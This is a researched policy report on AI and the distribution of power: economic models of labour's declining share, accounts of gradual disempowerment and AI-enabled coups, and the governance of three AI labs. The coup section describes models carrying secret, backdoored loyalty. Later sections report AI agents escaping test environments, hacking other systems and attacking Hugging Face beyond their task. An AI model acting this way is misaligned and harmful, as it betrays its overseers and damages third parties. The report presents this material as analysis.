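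People could lose economic influence even if their pay doesn't fall. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep expanding for the economy to grow, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, and crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary. In this model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. The cost of AI time caps wages for both kinds of work, as it did for the cook competing with an AI system.

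In the simplest version of the model, output is proportional to the economy's computing power plus the computing power needed to reproduce all human work. Suppose the economy has nine units of computing power and reproducing all human work would take one. Workers then receive a tenth of all income. If the economy's computing power grows to 99 units, they receive a hundredth, although their wages haven't changed. As computing power keeps growing, labour's share tends to zero.

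Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. He imagines sending some workers to a zone without AGI, where they would produce as much as they used to. If their work were worth less than that outside the zone, moving them there would increase the economy's output, and in a competitive market people take such easy gains. The argument weakens if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the automated economy for these resources. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand their supply. Some workers could still lose a lot even if total wages didn't fall. A translator could lose much of their income suddenly when AI learned to do the last part of the job that had required a person.

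A hypothetical example shows that the effect on labour's share can be large. In 2026, US employees received about half of national income. If their total pay stayed flat while output grew by 15% a year, the economy would be about four times as large after ten years and their share would be about 12%. All other income, including profits and rents, would be about seven times as large. Even if total pay grew by 3% a year, the employees' share would fall to about 17%.

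Workers with 12% of income would also have much less leverage in a strike. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped. In his model of the economy after AGI, people's work adds to what machines produce, so if half of these workers walked out, output would fall by only about 6%. So even where comparative advantage keeps people in work, it doesn't preserve their bargaining power.

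The model doesn't show how soon any of this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to do a person's work, labour would keep most of the income until the world had built vastly more computers. AI probably needs far less computing power than that for many jobs, and workers' bargaining power depends heavily on how much less.

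### AI-enabled coups

A report from the research organisation Forethought, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts with the reasons coups fail. Nobody can take over a country without soldiers who turn out and officials who keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

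A leader could remove this obstacle by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Davidson and his co-authors call this singular loyalty. If a president ordered the arrest of the supreme court, some police officers would probably refuse, but machines built to obey the president would not. The president might have introduced those machines legally over several years, arguing that they were cheaper or that a rival country was doing the same.

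An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. A senior person at an AI company, or a spy who had got into its systems, could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help them take power. If the company then used that model to build later ones, it might pass the loyalty on. Governments could install these models in ministries and armies without knowing about the hidden loyalty.

A small group, such as a company's executives, could also gain exclusive access to an AI system far ahead of anything rivals or the government could use, perhaps because AI had sped up the company's own research. Millions of copies could plan strategy, find weaknesses in computer networks and design weapons, so the group would need few human helpers who might report it. This danger is greatest when one company has a long lead. By November 2026, the best released models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored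 about the same on Epoch's index, which is reassuring, but nobody outside the companies can compare their unreleased models.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and to let independent auditors check for hidden loyalties. They also want several bodies, including those that oversee the government, to have access to advanced systems. An AI that refuses unlawful orders is not fully obedient, so this protection gives up some control over AI to limit what its controllers can do. It also gives considerable power to whoever writes the rules for refusing. A president and a court may disagree about which of them is breaking the law, and the AI would need some way to choose between them.

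| Account | Who ends up with power | Does anyone have to intend it? | Most doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Automated institutions that people no longer steer | No | Competition defeats every attempt to hold back |
| The intelligence curse | Governments and companies that control AI | No, neglect is enough | Votes lose their force once rulers don't need workers |
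| AI-enabled coup | One leader or a small group | Yes | The group gets far enough ahead without anyone stopping it |

### How much leverage is enough?

The first two accounts leave open how much others must depend on people for people to stay well off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) answers this with a bargaining model in which humanity and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI remains an obedient tool, the people who control it take its place in the model, and the question is how they will treat everyone else.

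Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in people's hands. People would then need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Owners who don't care about people's welfare will give up that tenth only if people's cooperation is worth more than that, meaning the machines' output would fall by more than a tenth without people. Even then, people may not get it, because if the owners have much more bargaining power, they will pay only enough to keep people working, which may be less than people had before AI.

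People can also bargain by threatening to do damage. In Mohseni's model, the value of their cooperation and the damage they could do must together exceed the share they need. If owners didn't need people at all, people would have to be able to destroy or block more than a tenth of output. Mohseni expects this power to shrink as the economy grows. A blockade that does a fixed amount of damage would lose power this way, but a court that can take a percentage of a company's revenue becomes more powerful as the company grows. Someone still has to enforce the court's order, and if AI systems do that, the court's power depends on whom they obey.

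Owners' need for people as a group also isn't enough to protect each person. If any of a million technicians could maintain a data centre, none could demand more than the lowest pay another would accept, even though the owners need technicians. A union could give them more bargaining power, and so could control of something scarce, such as chip factories. But if a country controls the factories, the country gains that power, and its citizens benefit only if their government shares the gains.

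Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less on people as it improves, and does not derive this from the model. People could keep their leverage if new tasks for them kept appearing. The model also leaves out affection and habit unless they change how much one side cares about the other, and much of the case against the 2025 accounts depends on these two factors.

### Pensioners, children and shareholders

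Pensioners produce little that employers would pay for, yet rich countries spend more on them than on almost any other group. The same countries give children years of free schooling, though children don't vote or earn money. If governments valued people only for their economic output, pensioners at least would be much worse off.

Children and pensioners have little economic leverage, but other people protect them. Parents work and vote, and children will grow up to pay taxes. Workers support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old, and pensioners themselves vote in large numbers. Votes and affection can therefore replace economic leverage for part of a population while another part still does the work. After full automation, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position. They would still be a majority of voters, but they could no longer count on workers to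 strike on their behalf.

Duvenaud expects people living on a government income to spend much of their time fighting over it. He told 80,000 Hours that many would feel forced to become "full-time activists", because persuading the government to give them more would be the only way to get ahead. Democracies already cope with this kind of lobbying from pensioners' organisations, but it would be harder to cope if every citizen depended on lobbying.

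*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the paper's economic argument unconvincing as it stands, because some people would still draw large incomes from shares and other assets after wages had disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy as a reason to doubt that ownership is enough. It began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of these families stayed rich for generations afterwards, so their history is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they will end up poor. The objection about asset income is a good answer to the fear that humans in general will lose their wealth to machines, but it offers little reassurance about people who own almost nothing, who are Drago and Laine's main concern.

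### Would votes and laws still work?

Voters could respond before they lose their leverage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of company for AI systems to run, lists several options. Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, let AI-run companies grow only as they build a record of trustworthiness, or require developers to train models in different ways so that the models don't all share the same goals. Governments could also redistribute income, particularly to people who lose their jobs to automation.

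To share the gains from AI, governments would first have to find the income it generates. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) examines the conditions under which they can observe, capture and sustain that income. Profits from AI arise inside cloud contracts, chip supply chains and business software. Norway's oil income was easier to track because tax officials could measure how much oil came out of the North Sea, and the oil fields could not move to another country.

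Drago calls the curse a set of incentives and said on the Limitless Podcast that governments and companies were not guaranteed to follow them. Drago and Laine also accept that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but they think material incentives outweigh it in the long run. Their evidence includes the ancient shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron later allowed rulers to arm much more of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. States that ignored such changes risked losing wars to states that adapted.

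Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar objection to simply restricting AI. The more a restriction costs, the more companies gain by getting around it. If only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. They therefore regard limits on AI as stopgaps and think lasting ones would need international agreement.

Generous countries do not always lose out so badly to their competitors. Denmark has for decades collected a much larger share of national income in tax than the United States, and it remains rich and democratic. Companies accept high taxes there partly because Denmark offers them healthy and educated workers. Drago and Laine could reply that this benefit would disappear once companies no longer needed workers. That would be true of companies that can easily move, but less so of data centres, which stay where they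 are for years and need reliable power and courts that protect property. A government could keep taxing data centres without losing them immediately.

### Assistants on the citizens' side

If AI gives governments and companies better advisers, it could do the same for citizens. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that AI agents who know their users' preferences could attend public deliberations on their behalf, first locally and eventually nationally. Few people have time to read planning proposals or draft laws, but their agents could read them all and object where necessary. Lawmakers would no longer have to rely on occasional elections to guess what citizens want. The paper suggests that people might not want such agents to replace human participation entirely.

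Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates among their possible remedies, so they don't think the idea refutes their argument. The main reply, in Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview with Duvenaud, is that competition rewards firms and governments that leave people out, even if your personal AI is perfectly aligned with you. Like a good lawyer, that AI can help you get the best deal available, but it can't make the other side need a deal.

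The reply is convincing about wages, since an assistant can't make its user's work worth more than the work of the machine that replaces them. It is weaker about politics, because citizens often fail to act when they don't know what is happening or can't organise, and assistants could help with both while votes still counted. They might also help countries agree on limits. Drago and Laine hope for such cooperation tools but expect AI to replace workers before the tools are ready.

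Assistants can also weaken the judgement they are supposed to represent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone might submit a comment to a public consultation that doesn't express what they care about, even though they could have written one that did. The study found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Such risk was more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly.

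A rate below one in a thousand suggests that most Claude users keep their own judgement, at least within a conversation. The study can't show whether institutions are becoming less dependent on people, which is what the three 2025 accounts are about. But the users' ratings suggest that customers may not choose the assistants that best protect their independence.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual accounts treat technology as the main actor and give people too small a role. He argues that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* always reinforces the danger. Companies automate, gain influence and automate more, while the public puts up little meaningful opposition. Yet people have resisted, redirected or found unexpected uses for many technologies. They also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear that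 a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of AGI could therefore set off a political conflict before AGI exists, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

He is right that the paper says far more about pressures to automate than about the people who would fight them. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But unions, churches and political parties can try to influence them too, and people who expect to lose their livelihoods have a strong reason to join those efforts. A prolonged loss of control without serious resistance is therefore less likely than the paper suggests.

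Resistance would not necessarily help the public. A government facing mass protests might buy automated police sooner, and a frightened public might hand emergency powers to the kind of leader Davidson and his co-authors worry about. Jedlička shows that more outcomes are possible than the gradual accounts allow, but he doesn't show which are likely.

Strikes and refusals work best while employers and armies still depend on people. Dockworkers or soldiers who were no longer needed would gain little by refusing to work. Mohseni therefore recommends making binding arrangements while people can still halt the move to more independent AI, since any later agreement would reflect their weaker position.

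## Who has legal control of the three companies?

An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Google's two founders can together outvote all other shareholders. The public elects none of these people. Governments can limit what the companies sell and to whom, as the US government did twice to Anthropic in 2026. But neither American nor European law requires a company to get approval before building a superintelligent system.

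### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its initial public offering had closed. The new shareholders own part of the company but have almost no control over it. Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation in its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that explained the offering to investors. The company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

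Two special shares carry most of the power at Anthropic, and neither includes a claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including who fills the remaining three board seats. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

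Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law normally requires the board and then shareholders to approve a merger, a sale of nearly all a company's assets or a change to its charter. The trust's four directors can therefore block any of these in the board vote, and the founders can block them in the shareholder vote. The founders can also defeat any proposal that ordinary shareholders put forward.

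Shareholders never vote on whether to release a model. The founders influence that decision through their jobs, since Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Daniela Amodei, its president, chairs the board. The trustees have no direct say. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a launch, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. The board could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

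All that takes time, so the trustees need early warning. Before the offering, Anthropic's charter entitled them to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The post also notes that the chief executive, Amodei, could usually break ties and that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors on each side, so the trust had no working majority against him at that point.

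The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, before appointing anyone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but this does not give the committee a veto. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four trustees in office in October: the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The list supports him, since these trustees would probably recognise a conflict of interest sooner than a flaw in a safety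 test.

The founders' share expires once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares, so public shareholders' votes count most when the founders are divided. After the founders' share expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows hostile takeovers.

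The trust's share has no expiry date, but others can still take away its powers. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees hold a separate class of shares that carry votes on only a few matters. If he is right, the trust is a strong barrier against investors who want faster profits but a much weaker one against the founders, who would need only their employees' support.

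The public purpose is also hard to enforce. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the filing as leaving the company "wiggle room". A duty to balance three interests allows many different decisions, and Delaware lets only shareholders sue over it. To sue a listed company, they must own $2 million worth of shares or 2% of all shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November, about 22,500 shares were worth $2 million.

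### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of its nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation. At that point the foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation has control despite its minority stake because it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

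The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to stop the change, because both states supervise charities. They agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety and security committee can demand precautions, up to halting a release, even for a model that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

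This power is more direct than any that Anthropic's trustees have, because the committee can stop a model without first replacing a board. But the committee is less independent when the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, since people who have just approved a launch as company directors are unlikely to reverse it as foundation directors. When the restructuring took effect, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director who was not also a company director. Delaware required at least one more such director within a year. Altman sat on both boards.

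In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Brockman said in September 2026 that the contract no longer depends on AGI. If so, the panel has nothing left to decide. California, besides setting conditions for OpenAI, sued the company in November 2026 over an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, alleging that its safeguards had been inadequate, the Los Angeles Times reported.

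OpenAI's history is the best evidence that a legal power may be hard to use. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they acted against a popular chief executive.

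### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Alphabet owns all of DeepMind, and no trust or foundation controls it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, although they own a far smaller part of the company. Those shares generally lose their extra votes when the founders sell them. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors have no legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose.

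No independent body can stop DeepMind from releasing a model. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never disclosed the board's members. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Committees of employees now review the models. Google also publishes a Frontier Safety Framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it would respond to them, but Google can rewrite the framework.

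Google abandoned its pledge to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands, which shows that a founder's agreement with a parent company gives little protection when nobody outside can enforce it. Alphabet does have one practical advantage over the other two companies, because its advertising business is so profitable that it doesn't need to release a risky model to pay its bills. But the decision to hold one back would rest with its managers, its board and ultimately Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together control most of the shareholder votes.

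### What governments have done

Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company's products from defence work, including work by other contractors. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

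The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A military buyer can reasonably worry that a supplier might change a system during an operation. But a company that can't influence its model can't correct it or switch it off, so the ruling penalises an ability that every plan for keeping AI under control requires.

The designation did not end all of Anthropic's work with the government. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (June 2026) cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing only unspecified national security concerns. As Goldstein describes it, the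 order was based on nationality rather than location, so a French engineer living in Ohio would have lost access. Goldstein wrote within days of the order, while the two sides were still arguing in public, so his account can't show how long the restriction lasted. Anthropic has since released newer models. Even a short-lived order would show that the US government can restrict who uses a model almost overnight.

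The European Union has broader formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, test the models, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's figures. A year of sales at that rate would make the maximum fine about $2 billion. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, so it could pay such a fine, but losing its European customers would do it far more harm.

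On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that these incidents are covered by the AI Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission could remove a superintelligent system from sale in Europe but might have no authority over one that a company kept for itself.

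American states have less power over releases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but doesn't require them to get the state's permission to release a model.

### Withholding, selling or shutting down a superintelligence

The table shows who inside each company could lawfully give each order if the company had built a superintelligent system but not yet released it.

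| Order | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold it | The chief executive or the board | The chief executive, the board or the foundation's safety committee | Google's management or Alphabet's board |
| Sell it to another owner | The board, plus a shareholder vote if it makes up nearly all the company's assets | The same, with directors whom the foundation can replace | Alphabet's board, probably without a shareholder vote |
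| Shut it down | The chief executive or the board | The chief executive or the board; the committee's power clearly covers only releases | Google's management or Alphabet's board |

Withholding a system from sale is the easiest order to give, because a company needs nobody's permission not to sell something. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. But a company can still use a system it withholds from customers, and most outside controls apply to sales.

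A sale would face more obstacles. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could refuse it, and so could the founders if it went to a shareholder vote. Alphabet's board could probably approve a sale without a shareholder vote, because DeepMind's best model would be unlikely to count as nearly all of such a large company's assets. The US government can block a foreign buyer on security grounds, use export controls to stop a company from sending the model abroad, or ask a court to stop a merger that would reduce competition.

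The law is least developed on shutting down a running system. A court can order a company to stop breaking a particular law, but the case may take months. The Commission can withdraw a product from Europe but can't shut down computers in the United States. A US president might claim emergency powers to order an immediate shutdown, and the courts would have to decide whether those powers go that far. Companies that supply computing power also have contractual rights. Anthropic's suppliers, for example, have agreements covering what happens if it fails to pay its rent, although Zinner notes that having such rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

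### Where the public has a say

Voters have a closer formal link to OpenAI than to the other two companies, because California and Delaware elect the attorneys general who can enforce the conditions on its restructuring. The two states have about 40 million people, roughly one in 200 of the world's population. Other Americans can vote for the president and Congress, who control export restrictions and military purchasing. Europeans have indirect influence over the European Commission through their governments and the European Parliament.

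Buying shares gives people almost no additional say. Anthropic told prospective investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote, Lichtenberg reported, and ordinary Alphabet shareholders can't outvote Page and Brin. The public has no vote on who becomes an Anthropic trustee or a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Someone in Kenya or Brazil can press their own government to keep a model out of the country, but has no formal part in deciding whether an American company builds it.

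## What have the leaders said since about who should be in control?

During 2026 all three leaders accepted that someone outside the frontier labs should check the labs' work. Amodei gave the fullest answer and changed it the most. In January he called substantially slowing AI untenable, but by November he wanted laws to limit how fast companies could improve their models. Hassabis proposed a US-led body to test frontier models. Altman proposed limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people, but did not say who would enforce them.

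| Proposal | Who decides? | By what procedure? | Who can stop a company? | What if a rival refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | The government, advised by outside testers | Mandatory tests of large models | The government, for four kinds of danger | An American rival breaks the law; an adversary gets no advanced chips |
| Hassabis, July | A US-led standards body | Tests of frontier models | The body could coordinate a slowdown | Depends on what legal force the body has |
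| Amodei, September and November | Companies at first, then governments | Embedded evaluators, then laws that limit speed | Only the company itself, until a law passes | Anthropic takes some steps alone; the rest need a law or a treaty |
| Altman and Brockman, November | AI labs and "society" | Safeguards at each capability threshold | Not specified | Not specified |

### Who might seize power?

In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* ranked the groups that might use powerful AI to seize control. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. He found it awkward to include companies like his own, but did so because they own the data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people.

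He doubted that ordinary corporate governance could handle this danger. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile weapons, use their products for propaganda, or let one person use vast computing power without answering to anyone. Such promises would make an early breach easier to recognise, but a company prepared to seize power would be willing to break them.

Amodei also accepted the main premise of the intelligence curse. He wrote that democracy depends partly on the economy needing the whole population, and that it might stop working if people lost that leverage. The basic income and wage insurance he proposed later in the year would replace lost wages but would not restore that leverage.

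He did not think slowing down was realistic. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, autocracies would continue. He thought development could be slowed only slightly. By denying autocracies advanced chips, democracies could gain a few years' lead and use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

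For now, he wanted governments to pass limited rules and learn whether the evidence supported stronger ones. He worried that heavy regulation would destroy economic value, coerce people who might be right to doubt the risks, and provoke a backlash. He also thought there was a decent chance that evidence of imminent, concrete danger would eventually justify much stronger action.

Reviewers mostly took Amodei's essay seriously. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz called it good in many respects and said it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) evaluates whether the essay's recommendations could guide state and federal lawmakers. Quartz summed up Amodei's worry as power growing faster than institutions.

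The essay is less fair to people who are more pessimistic than Amodei. He used "doomerism" for the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. But someone can conclude from evidence and argument that an AI takeover is very likely. Amodei did answer one such argument, that training on many different tasks will teach AI to seek power. He replied that it relies on too many hidden assumptions about how models generalise, and that real models have turned out to be psychologically messier than the theory predicts. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people who think a takeover is very likely are thinking religiously.

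### Testing AI like aircraft

By June, Amodei thought the limited rules were no longer enough. Mythos Preview's ability to find software vulnerabilities had convinced him that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models the way the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. If the tester found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four dangers and protect it against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department's vaguely justified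 order against Anthropic that month shows why a company might want such protection.

This proposal does well on the four tests. It has a decision-maker, a procedure and someone who can say no, and an American company that refused to comply would be breaking the law. Amodei left open whether the testers would be a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. That choice matters. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

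The larger gap is that the government would gain power over a model's release but not over how the company used it before then. An airliner is dangerous mainly when it carries passengers, but a model that can do AI research could be dangerous while still inside the company that built it. The company could use it to build a stronger model without releasing either.

Amodei also wanted limits on the state. He proposed banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and requiring those used abroad to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. A panel of lawyers or judges might have an off switch. He would also stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk to analyse for surveillance. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. That right would give citizens some of the protection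 that advocates of personal AI assistants hope for, although a government could still run a thousand copies of a model against a citizen's single copy.

Amodei also described his coalition of democracies in more detail than the entente of 2024. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression. But each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the others could not overrule the United States. Amodei also did not describe any way to expel a member that broke the rules.

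### Hassabis's US-led testing body

At Davos in January, Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would help society get the transition right but would require coordination. Amodei also wanted more time, but said competition with China prevented it. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he argued, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Critics could object that two chief executives should not settle the pace of AI between themselves.

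In July Hassabis proposed involving more people, through a US-led standards body that would test frontier models. Axios reported that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. In 2025 he had favoured an international inspectorate and a body like the United Nations. A US-led body would be quicker to set up because the three companies are American or have American parents, so one government could compel them all to take part.

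Moving faster would give fewer people a say, because people outside the United States would have to rely on American testers. Ryan's objection to inspectors from Amodei's coalition also applies here. A Chinese lab would have little reason to hand its best model to a body led by its main rival.

The body's power over American companies would depend on the law behind it. Coordinating a slowdown is easier than ordering one, but it works only while every important company cooperates. Hassabis can't promise that even Google would, since he no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day.

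### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

On the second weekend of September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work and public decisions can keep up. Employees had raised the idea first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts a July appeal by 1,134 AI lab staff among the earlier calls.

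Amodei's two reasons were the recent speed-up in AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet by turning hijacked computers into a persistent network, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

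He also explained why he had thought earlier calls for a pause, such as those in 2023, made little sense. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers could now use extra time well. This is a good argument for slowing down in 2026. But today's models may likewise be too limited to teach researchers much about a superintelligence, and a company could use the same argument next year to say that the useful time to slow down is still to come.

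Amodei adopted only some of what he had rejected in January. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and his positions in both months rely on denying chips to autocracies. But he now hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. In June he had thought powerful AI likely if scaling continued for another year or two, so the extra time would roughly double the wait. That is a substantial slowdown, and more than the slight moderation he had thought possible eight months earlier. The Hugging Face attack was also the kind of evidence he had said in January would justify stronger measures.

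### Can companies employ their own watchdogs?

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require such evaluators everywhere.

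Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Reece (2026) writes in *Pacing the frontier* that this "feels big" because the two men agree on so little.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, was much less impressed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepted that Amodei was sincere and right about the dangers of commercial competition, but pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. He thought Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

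Karpf concentrated on the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to accept those supervisors, and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from it. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn a fifth as much may soon apply for one. He quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

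The point about authority is right. Until a law requires evaluators, they can embarrass Anthropic but can't make it do anything. The point about pay is weaker as an argument for government supervision, because bank supervisors also earn less than bankers and sometimes go to work for them. METR has also been more critical of Anthropic than Andersen was of Enron. In November it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. But when METR published its own estimate of the speed-up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that evidence could help other developers go faster. If evaluators can see everything but can't publish it, the public has to trust both them and Anthropic.

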